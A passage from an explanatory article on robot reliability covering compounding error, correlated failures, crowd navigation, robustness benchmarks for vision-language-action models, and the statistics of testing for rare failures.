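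Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved guarantees for two of these exceptions. In a stable system, the policy only needs to carry out long enough sequences of actions before it looks again. Many robot arms are close to stable because a fast low-level controller keeps the arm on its commanded path. In other systems, engineers can add small random disturbances while the expert demonstrates the task, so that the recordings show how to correct for them. Neither method needs an expert to label the robot's own mistakes. But a robot that carries out eight actions at a time, at ten a second, goes 0.8 seconds without reacting to anything new.

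Engineers can thus often control compounding error, at least while the robot works under the conditions of its training. The proofs assume that tasks start in the same range of situations and that the robot moves as it did in the demonstrations. A new kitchen or a worn gripper breaks these assumptions, and the closed loop then magnifies the effect. In the example without recovery, poor light that raised the error rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 would raise the share of runs with an error from 10% to 63%.

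### One bad condition for a whole trip

A robot's inputs on a real trip depend on one another. If one image from a car's camera shows fog, the next almost certainly will too. Statistical estimates of a model's reliability usually treat its inputs as independent draws. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should assess both the accuracy of each model on separate images and the behaviour of the whole robot over time, including what it does with its models' outputs. For example, a drone may come to no harm if it fails to detect a distant bird, but it will hit a nearby tree if it keeps missing it.

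Misses that occur together can make a crash far more likely than independent misses at the same average rate. Suppose a drone's vision misses trees in 1% of images, and the drone crashes if it misses the same tree ten times in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the tree in any given ten images would be $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$. But if the misses all come from the one trip in a hundred on which the sun shines straight into the camera, the drone will crash on that trip. A test on shuffled images would give a miss rate of 1% in both cases.

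A condition can also affect many robots at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described cars standing in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. The procedure had worked in smaller outages, and a test of one car at one dark light would probably have found nothing wrong. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that a system that treats each vehicle as independent may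 have difficulty resolving this.

### When the same image needs a different action

Bagnell also describes a drone that learned from a human pilot, using DAgger, to fly through a dense forest. It flew almost as well as the pilot, but many of its crashes happened in the same way. The drone dodged a tree, the tree left the camera's narrow field of view, and the drone then flew sideways into it while avoiding the next one. The same movement in response to the same last image would have been safe if the drone had arrived from another direction, with nothing beside it.

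The school bus cases show why tests also need to cover what happens after the robot's first response. The robotaxi correctly stopped at the flashing lights but failed when it moved off again, so a test that ended when it stopped would have recorded a success.

Bagnell considers memory the best hope for the drone, since a policy that remembers the tree can avoid it. Memory also gives the policy many more possible inputs. If engineers could sort everything the drone sees into only ten kinds of observation, a policy without memory would have ten inputs to check, while one that used the last two seconds, at ten observations a second, would have $10^{20}$.

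## What do people near the robot add to the problem?

People move, change course when a robot approaches, and remember how the last robot behaved, whereas the trees in Bagnell's forest stood still no matter what the drone did.

### Ten people at once

Suppose that each of ten people near a robot can do one of five things in the next second: stand still, or step forward, back, left or right. The number of combinations is

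$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

Over two seconds there are 95 trillion. Having ten people nearby is not unusual. In a crowd with one person per square metre, about ten stand within 1.8 metres of the robot.

Most of these combinations never happen, because people in a crowd do not move independently. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers walked beside delivery robots in Seoul. In one very busy area, most people walked quickly, faced forward and kept pace with the people in front of them.

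A planner, the part of the software that chooses the robot's path, can also group the combinations. If all that matters is whether the robot passes each person on the left or the right, ten people leave only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), which uses a grouping of about this size, the groups contain workable paths only if the planner generates them while the robot is running. The robot's makers therefore cannot write the groups down beforehand.

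### People respond to the robot

Let $m_t$ be the movements of the people at moment $t$. These depend on the history $h_t$, which includes the robot's own movements, and on what people have come to expect of such robots, here called $b$. Their behaviour therefore follows a conditional distribution, $P(m_t \mid h_t, b)$. If $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a_t$, and the robot's sensors capture the whole history, a particular encounter of $T$ steps has probability

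$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(m_t \mid h_t, b)$$

A software update changes $\pi$. People then see different movements and respond differently, so rare encounters may become common, even if nobody's expectations have changed. Later $b$ changes too, as people notice the robot's new behaviour.

Robotaxis show both effects. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a passenger said that other drivers dared to cut in because the car did not compete for lanes. Passengers also complained of frequent hard braking. The car's caution thus created situations that a more assertive car would meet less often.

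Waymo has since made its cars "confidently assertive", according to *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). A Waymo manager told Bindley that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One San Francisco pedestrian was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front on a crossing, and he concluded that the company had changed the programming. Pedestrians recorded before the change expected a different car, so those recordings are a poor guide to how people will behave around the new one.

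### Learning and probing

Some people go further and test what a robot will do. In a Japanese shopping mall, children persistently blocked a robot's path, and some kicked or hit it. Brščić and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, built a statistical model of when this happened, which reduced the abuse by letting the robot leave before trouble started. Kanda, Nomura and colleagues (2016), in *Why do children abuse robots?*, interviewed children who had attacked the robot. Most had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed the abuse. In Seoul, adult pedestrians also experimented with delivery robots, fiddling with their antennas and opening the lids of their food compartments.

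Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to argue that pedestrians will exploit cars that always yield. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that waiting for a car costs a pedestrian $w$ seconds, that being hit would be as bad as losing $C$ seconds, and that the car fails to stop with probability $p$. Stepping out is then worthwhile if $pC < w$, or

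$$p < \frac{w}{C}$$

If $w$ is 10 and $C$ is a million, the pedestrian should step out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 100,000. A human driver may be drunk or distracted, so the pedestrian waits. If the car is certain to stop, the pedestrian goes first every time. Millard-Ball concluded that always yielding would slow self-driving cars in cities and might hamper their adoption, according to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time.

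The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* pointed out that the argument assumes pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves. Pedestrians apparently can in places where robotaxis operate. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 people in US cities with driverless cars, and 50 mentioned the sensors as a way to recognise the cars.

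The assumption that the cars always yield is weaker. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a Washington Post journalist who recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing. Not everyone tries to exploit the cars, either. Ten of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed described road users taking advantage of the cars, for example by cutting them off or stepping out in front of them, but 19 described being more cautious around the cars and 17 described letting them pass.

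Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a small vehicle that does not always yield. Whenever its path conflicted with a pedestrian's, it chose randomly between full and half speed every half second. The probabilities came from a game-theoretic model in which yielding becomes more likely as the two get closer but is never certain. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times, and the pedestrian went first in 57% of the conflicts.

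These results probably do not carry over to real streets. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and participants knew that a person on board could stop it. The model fitted their behaviour best when a collision counted as only three seconds of lost time. The person on board made three emergency stops, and after each one the participant said they had been deliberately testing that person. They would have behaved less aggressively without this protection. A safety measure that people know about can therefore change the robot's inputs.

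### Signals and suspended rules

When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, a car should go. Ordinary drivers also set rules aside. A Waymo manager gave Bindley the example of a delivery truck that blocks a lane beside a double yellow line. Drivers must not cross the line, but they must not obstruct traffic either. A person would cross the line to get around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same. A maker who wants to write down the expected action for every situation has to decide each time which rule to set aside.

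People also negotiate with signals that traffic codes don't define. Of the 52 people in the study by Nordhoff and colleagues, 31 mentioned making eye contact with human drivers, and 20 mentioned using hand signals or movements of the head or body. Some did the same with driverless cars, although 25 were unsure whether the cars could understand such signals. One participant always waves at the cars' cameras, but a similar wave from a driver at a junction could mean "go ahead". Engineers can train a robot on common gestures, but people make up new ones when they need them. For example, someone carrying a sofa may point with a foot.

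People also read a robot's movements as signals, whether or not its makers intended them that way. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a "halting problem" in which self-driving cars stop for no obvious reason, and other road users cannot tell whether the cars are yielding. Some cars seemed to be waiting for another driver, but then moved off just as that driver did.

### The freezing robot problem

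Conventional planners predict where each person will go, mark those places as blocked and search for a path through what remains. When the surroundings become too complex, the planner classes every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this in *Unfreezing the Robot* and called it the freezing robot problem.

Uncertain predictions make freezing worse, because the planner has to block a larger area around each person. But Trautman and Krause found that uncertainty has little to do with the underlying problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) notes that a robot can freeze even if it predicts each person's path perfectly.

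Suppose three people, each 50 centimetres wide, walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. Even spacing leaves four gaps of 37.5 centimetres, and the robot is 60 centimetres wide. Given the exact paths the three would take in an empty corridor, the planner correctly finds that no gap is wide enough, and the robot stops. But one of the people would probably move 25 centimetres away from the wall to let the robot pass. The planner misses this because it predicts people's paths as if the robot were not there.

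The remedy is to predict the robot's path and the people's paths together. Trautman and Krause's method, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability for each path and multiplies these by a factor for mutual avoidance. If $r$ is the robot's path and $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are those of the people,

$$P(r, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid h) \;\propto\; \psi(r, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; P(r \mid h) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(f_i \mid h)$$

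The factor $\psi$ is close to 0 if any two paths come too near each other at the same moment, and close to 1 otherwise. In the corridor, it makes any future in which the robot and the people all keep going straight very unlikely. A future in which one person moves aside was fairly unlikely at first but is now among the most likely, so the robot can head for a gap that has not opened yet.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested an extended version of this method in 488 runs among real people. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended method.

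### When someone does not step aside

The robot in the corridor now depends on a person doing what the model predicts. That person may be looking at a phone, unable to move sideways easily, or curious to see what the robot does. If the robot moves at 1 metre a second and the people walk towards it at 1.4, they will meet from 5 metres apart in about two seconds. Within that time, the planner has to detect that the gap is not opening and the robot has to stop, which leaves it facing three people with no way past them.

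Encounters with people who do not step aside matter even if they are rare. If one person in 200 does not step aside and a robot passes 1,000 people a day, this will happen about five times a day. Makers can test "a person does not step aside" as a single condition, but the right response depends on who else is nearby and what they do when the robot brakes.

Another approach, described in *Frozone* (2020), does not rely on cooperation. It predicts which pedestrians could trap the robot and steers the robot away from them early. It is meant for crowds of up to about one person per square metre. In denser crowds, freezing is hard to avoid completely unless people cooperate.

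### People make up for robots' mistakes

People near a robot usually do help it, which counts against much of the argument so far. The researchers in Seoul found that people consistently gave way to the delivery robots, while the robots rarely moved to avoid them. *Walking with Robots* reports that earlier studies repeatedly observed "accommodation work", such as clearing a space for a robot or adapting to its movement. Many inputs that would make a robot act wrongly therefore cause no harm because someone steps aside, so in this respect a busy pavement can be easier for a robot than an unoccupied room full of fragile objects.

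However, this help can hide the robot's mistakes. If a delivery robot fails to detect a pedestrian who then walks around it, the robot's log may record a smooth trip. Eight of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed described driverless cars that kept going and caused near misses or collisions, forcing road users to take evasive action. A toddler or a blind pedestrian may not be able to do that.

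People may also help less as they come to trust robots more. Nordhoff and colleagues cite experiments in which pedestrians crossed earlier in front of automated cars with an external display, because the display made them more confident.

### Simulated people

Makers can try to simulate human reactions before they release a policy. In a Waymo challenge, models receive 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and generate the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The score measures how closely features such as speed, distance from others and position on the road match the recordings. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists a score of 0.7855 for the best model, 0.8330 for the recorded behaviour, and 0.3985 for a simulation in which everything keeps moving at constant velocity. The best model's score is about nine-tenths of the way from the constant-velocity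 score to the score for recorded behaviour. The comparison is approximate because the organisers revise the scoring every year, as *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains.

In this challenge the model controls every vehicle, including the self-driving car, so the simulated drivers never have to respond to an unexpected move by a car outside the model's control. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested such responses by creating 2,636 scenarios in which the self-driving car departs from the recording, for example by turning a different way, changing lanes or slowing down. They chose conflicts that the other drivers could reasonably avoid. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, at least one hit the car in 83% of the scenarios.

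Simulated drivers did much better than that, but still badly. The three best models caused about 0.14 collisions with the car per eight-second scenario, compared with about 0.01 when the same models controlled all the vehicles. Models that matched the recordings more closely did not always react better. An engineer who tested a new driving policy against these simulated drivers would see many crashes that a person in the other car would have prevented.

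The newest simulators react better. In *AutoWorld* (2026), separate software drove the self-driving car, and the collision rate between it and the simulated vehicles was 10% to 13%, compared with 35% to 38% for an earlier model. But a lower rate does not show that the simulated drivers avoid collisions the way people do.

*ReactDrive* (2026) generates video of the traffic a car would see if it made a different manoeuvre from the one recorded, such as a right turn. Human judges preferred its videos to those of other systems, including for how the surrounding vehicles responded. They could judge only whether the responses looked plausible, because no recording shows what those drivers would have done if the car had turned.

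## What happens to current robot models when conditions change?

Engineers can put a simulated robot arm through the same task hundreds of times and change one thing, which they can't do with traffic on a real street. Many such experiments build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate or a tin of soup in a basket. Most vision-language-action models succeed in more than 95% of LIBERO runs. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects have moved by amounts too small to notice. A high score therefore mainly shows that a model can repeat the tasks it was trained on.

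### A moved camera or a different starting pose

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on thousands of variants of these tasks, covering seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates of four of the models.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% | 86% | 95% |
| Camera position | 60% | 16% | 66% | 4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37% | 7% | 25% | 50% |
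| Object layout | 77% | 70% | 70% | 34% |
| Wording of the instruction | 82% | 61% | 63% | 72% |
| Lighting | 86% | 80% | 73% | 59% |
| Background | 92% | 79% | 68% | 80% |
| Image quality | 77% | 79% | 76% | 25% |

Fei and colleagues summarise the worst results as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Some were modest, such as turning the camera by 2 degrees, but others moved it as far as 75 degrees around the scene or doubled its distance. The arm's starting joint angles changed by 0.1 to 0.5 overall, presumably in radians, which is 6 to 29 degrees.

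The robot's hardware affects which changes matter. OpenVLA-OFT receives images from a main camera and from a wrist camera that moves with the gripper. When the main camera moved, the full version succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 17% for a version without the wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

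### Instructions that make no difference

Rewording the instruction lowered success less than most other changes, but this does not necessarily mean that the models understand language well. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks that involve putting a named grocery in a basket. Its success rate fell almost to zero when they asked for a different grocery in the same scene. In one run, the instruction was to pick up the butter, and the arm fetched the soup it had fetched in training.

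Zhou and colleagues saw the same with other models. An arm that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing made nearly the same movements when the instruction was replaced with "xxx". When they removed the bottle, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood.

In much of the training data, the picture alone shows which task the robot is about to do, so a model can learn to ignore the instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. Instructions matter more when several tasks share a scene. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded with 53% of the reworded instructions for the LIBERO tasks that share one kitchen scene, compared with 99% for the grocery tasks.

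A nonsense instruction that sets the arm moving counts as a behaviour-changing input, because the makers would expect the robot to wait or ask. But the arm moves exactly as it always does, so engineers who look only for changes in its movements will not notice the problem.

Models also learn where objects usually are. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 length units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 succeeded in some runs up to about 0.4 units. The models also had trouble combining familiar skills. A model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but it consistently failed when one instruction included both.

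*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduced LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark that tests new combinations more systematically. The best model, again π0.5, succeeded in 64.0% of runs with new spatial arrangements and 21.2% of those with new combinations of tasks.

### Small errors in the arm's movements

These changes all affect the robot's inputs. A worn motor or a knock can also make the arm move differently from how the policy commanded. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes such faults among its 17 perturbations: six to the images, five to the arm's actions, three to the surroundings and three to the instruction.

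Errors in the actions did the most damage. Adding random noise of 2.5% of the largest allowed action value cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% cut it to zero. Guo and colleagues attribute this to compounding error.

BYOVLA is an add-on that finds distracting parts of an image and paints over them. In the same study, it raised success by 22.3 percentage points when some pixels were dead, but by only 4.0 points on average across all the image faults. It made no measurable difference under the other kinds of perturbation.

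In this study, π0 was 5.1 points more robust than the related model π0-FAST. Fei and colleagues found the reverse in the final version of their test, where π0-FAST scored 61.6% and π0 scored 53.6%. To choose the more robust model, an engineer would have to know which disturbances the robot would encounter.

### Changes in the middle of a task

Real surroundings also change while a robot is working. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* imitates this with 20 midway changes, such as moving the plate after the arm has picked up the bowl. The researchers ran 17 policies on eight tasks. On average, the policies succeeded in 89% of ordinary runs, 57% of runs with a change made beforehand and 63% of runs with a change made midway. The drop for midway changes averaged 26.5 percentage points and ranged from 16.7 to 32.5 across policies.

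A policy's score in ordinary runs was a poor predictor of its robustness. FastWAM scored higher than π0.5 in ordinary runs (97.8% to 93.3%) but lower when something changed midway through the run (70.1% to 73.8%). The next table shows how differently five of the strongest policies responded to changes made before the run, with results averaged over the eight tasks.

| Policy | No change | Obstacle restricts the path | Tighter opening | Degraded images | Moved camera | Altered control timing |
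|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93% | 18% | 70% | 92% | 0% | 1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97% | 17% | 85% | 96% | 16% | 0% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98% | 14% | 88% | 96% | 38% | 4% |
| FastWAM | 98% | 20% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3% |
| LingBot-VA | 99% | 89% | 12% | 81% | 6% | 87% |

LingBot-VA was the only one of the five that usually got past the obstacle, but it mostly failed when the opening was tighter, which the others handled fairly well. FastWAM failed in nine out of ten runs when the images had faults such as noise or blur. A list of dangerous conditions for one of these policies would therefore be wrong for another. Some weaknesses are widespread, however. When control timing was altered, for example by a fixed delay, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of runs.

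The timing of a change also matters. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the destination moved before the run, but in only 29.2% when it moved midway. When the camera moved instead, the model succeeded in only 6.3% of runs if the move came before the run and 60.8% if it came midway, probably because a midway move leaves part of the run undisturbed.

To test whether seeing a change helps a robot, the researchers briefly froze the images, starting just before the change. When the change was a new obstacle in the arm's path, four of the five policies did better with frozen images. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 50% of these runs with frozen images, compared with 9% with live ones. The unfamiliar sight of an obstacle therefore seems to have disrupted the policies more than the obstacle itself.

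Taking new images more often did not reliably help either. Across five kinds of midway change, average success was 21.6% when the robot carried out its whole planned sequence of actions before taking a new image, 24.1% when it carried out half, and 19.2% when it carried out an eighth.

### Two changes at once

Suppose that a robot succeeds with probability $p_A$ under one change and $p_B$ under another. If the two changes cause failures independently, it succeeds under both with probability $p_A p_B$. The failures might also never overlap. In that case the success rate is lower, but as long as each run fails only if one of the changes alone would have made it fail, there is a limit:

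$$p_{AB} \ge p_A + p_B - 1$$

A result below this limit means that some runs failed only because the changes came together.

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of six kinds of change, with 2,000 runs for each pair. For every pair, the success rate was 2 to 11 percentage points lower than it would have been if the two changes had acted independently. The policy succeeded in 85.8% of runs with a new background, 57.3% with a moved camera, and 37.7% with both. If the two changes had acted independently, the combined rate would have been 49.1%. The lowest rate possible without an interaction is 43.1%, so these two changes did interact. Even so, an engineer could have predicted fairly well which pairs would be worst from the results for single changes alone.

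Some of the combinations in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gave results that nobody could have predicted this way. The table shows five of them for π0.5.

| Two changes | First alone | Second alone | If independent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter opening, recoloured object | 70.0% | 92.5% | 64.8% | 12.5% |
| Dropped object, instruction reworded midway | 65.3% | 94.2% | 61.5% | 17.5% |
| Blocked destination, displaced arm | 19.8% | 78.3% | 15.5% | 73.8% |
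| Degraded images, reworded instruction | 91.7% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| Resized object, new table surface | 80.8% | 94.2% | 76.1% | 80.8% |

In the first row, the limit is 62.5%. Taken at face value, the results mean that half of all runs failed only because a tighter opening was combined with a new object colour. It is hard to see why a new colour would affect the robot so much when it otherwise handles new colours well.

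The figure of 12.5% is also exactly one task in eight. The other four policies in this part of the study scored close to this, although their weaknesses differ widely. Perhaps one of the eight combined scenes worked normally and the other seven were nearly impossible for any policy because of how the researchers combined the changes. Reviewers had checked six times that the benchmark's 1,648 scenes could be completed, but each of those scenes contains only one change.

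The third row also points to a problem with the scenes. All five policies did far better with a blocked destination and a displaced arm (60% to 81%) than with the blocked destination alone (15% to 21%). An extra fault is unlikely to have helped all five, so the destination was probably easier to reach in the combined scenes. The dropped object may explain the result in the second row, since π0.5 succeeded less than 23% of the time in every combination that included one.

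Fei and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that changes interact, though the effects they found are much smaller. Their figures are averages over many scenes, which can hide individual scenes where two changes that are harmless alone cause a failure together. Wan and Wang found many such cases in their tests with photographs. Engineers can use results for single changes to estimate how often a policy will fail under a typical pair, but they have to test pairs to find the particular ones that make it fail.

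### Does broader training make a list unnecessary?

A maker does not need a list of dangerous inputs if the robot copes with nearly everything it meets. Newer models cope with more. When something changed midway through a run, π0 succeeded in 35% of runs, its successor π0.5 in 74%, and LingBot-VA, from 2026, in 82%. Part of the gap between π0 and π0.5 is because π0 succeeded in only 64% of runs even when nothing changed.

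The best evidence for this view comes from real homes. In 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. An unfamiliar home differs from the training homes in countless ways that no engineer selected, so success there is more convincing than success in a simulator. But a trial in a few homes reveals only failures that are fairly common.

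Training on deliberately varied data also helps. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated runs with many different cameras, backgrounds, lights and instructions. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Guo and colleagues trained a model to withstand disturbances and compared it with π0 on a real robot arm under four types of perturbation. Its success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's when both had learned from 25 demonstrations, and 30 points higher with 100.

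*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a large improvement from much less data. π0.5 was trained on 800 demonstrations with changes and 800 without, then tested on tasks for which its training included only demonstrations without changes.

| Kind of change | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Object moved | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Destination moved | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
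| Camera moved | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Arm displaced | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

A robot that has learned to avoid obstacles in one task can therefore avoid them in another, which is real generalisation. But obstacles account for about 15 of the 22 percentage points gained, and the policy still failed in four out of five runs when the camera was moved.

In all three training programmes, simulated and real, engineers had to choose in advance which disturbances to train for. For instance, Guo and colleagues' method repeatedly picks the most harmful perturbation from a set the researchers drew up. Robot models tend to remain weak against disturbances left out of training. Fei and colleagues did not vary the arm's starting pose in training, and the success rate when that pose changed rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

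Even when engineers train a model on one kind of change, it can still fail when that change takes a different form. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on Fei and colleagues' data. With a moved camera, it succeeded in about 10% of runs, while a comparable version without that training succeeded in 14%. One possible reason is that Fei and colleagues moved only the main camera, whereas *LIBERO-Pro2.0* can also change how several cameras are aligned with one another. Both teams would have listed these different changes as "moved camera".

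A training method that worked without examples of each disturbance would be a stronger reply. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes an attempt at one. Its model trained only on ordinary LIBERO runs, and its success rate fell 12.5 percentage points, from about 82% to 69.1%, under four kinds of visual change. OpenVLA-OFT, using only the main camera, fell 37.6 points, from about 95% to 57.7%. The new model started from a lower success rate and still failed in about three in ten runs with a visual change. But its success rate was nearly the same for all four kinds, between 68.4% and 70.0%, as one would hope from a model that had learned to ignore irrelevant appearance in general.

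### What success rates leave out

These experiments measure whether the robot finishes its task in time. An arm that stops when the camera moves and an arm that sweeps the dishes off the table both count as failures, though only the second endangers anyone. A drop of 26.5 points in the success rate could therefore mean many more accidents or hardly any more.

A successful run can also involve damage, because *LIBERO-Pro2.0* scores a run on whether the robot achieves the original goal and does not penalise hitting an obstacle on the way. The success rate would be the same if the obstacle were a child's hand. The policies that did better with frozen images may have avoided the obstacle by luck, or they may have pushed it aside. Fei and colleagues describe one failure in which the arm struck an extra object because it did not turn flexibly enough to get around it.

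The simulated kitchens contain no people and leave out some of the physics. When an object is meant to fall in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the software places it somewhere within the arm's reach, and nothing breaks or spills.

Behaviour can also change in ways that a success rate does not measure. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) studied a navigation model that sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing a movement. The researchers replaced its usual simulated camera with a lower, wide-angle one that matched the camera on their real robot. The instructions, the robot's positions and its previous path stayed the same, but the model wrote out its reasoning a quarter as often.

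## Why do rare sequences of inputs escape ordinary testing?

A robot arm that puts a bowl on a plate 500 times in a row without a failure could still have a true failure rate of several in a thousand. An arm that fails on average once in 200 attempts has about an 8% chance of completing 500 in a row. Under a statistical rule called the rule of three, 500 attempts without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 500, or 0.6%.

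### The rule of three

If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually rule out any value of $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest value they cannot rule out is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So after $n$ trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For the robot arm, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6%. At that rate, a household robot doing the task ten times a day would fail about once every 17 days.

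Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made this calculation for driverless cars at RAND, a US research institute. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If they caused one death, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

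Tests for more common harms need much less driving. The last column of the table gives the distance at which a test has an 80% chance of detecting that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers.

| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such harm, to show the rate is no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
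| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The same arithmetic applies to a home robot. To show that it seriously injures someone at most once in a million hours, its makers would need three million hours without such an injury. Twenty prototypes working eight hours a day would take 51 years. Ten thousand robots in customers' homes would take 38 days, but the customers would then be the test subjects. Most of those hours would also be uneventful. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* warns that random testing may use almost its whole budget on safe cases that reveal little, so engineers try to speed up testing in simulation.

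### Limits that aircraft engineers already knew

Two papers from 1993 had reached similar conclusions about critical software. Ladkin (2025) pointed out in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock cite neither. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this limit fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

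Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could fix each bug as they found it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Ordinary testing finds frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that each later fault takes longer to find, and that fixing it removes less risk. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

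Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should expect after it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing:

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. On this basis, an observer would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without a failure before expecting another billion hours of reliable operation.

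Engineers cannot avoid such long tests by running several separately written programs, letting them vote, and assuming that they fail independently. Both papers reject that assumption, because an input that makes one program fail is probably difficult and so more likely to make the others fail. Two vision networks, for example, might both miss the same glass door. Three programs that each failed on one input in 1,000 would all fail together on only one in a billion if their failures were independent, but more often if they tended to fail on the same inputs.

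Littlewood and Strigini later reviewed their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the results were only as trustworthy as the test equipment and the method of judging each answer. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Few household robots need to be as reliable as a flight computer, and a maker with a modest target may be able to show by testing that a robot meets it.

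### Two worlds with the same accident rate

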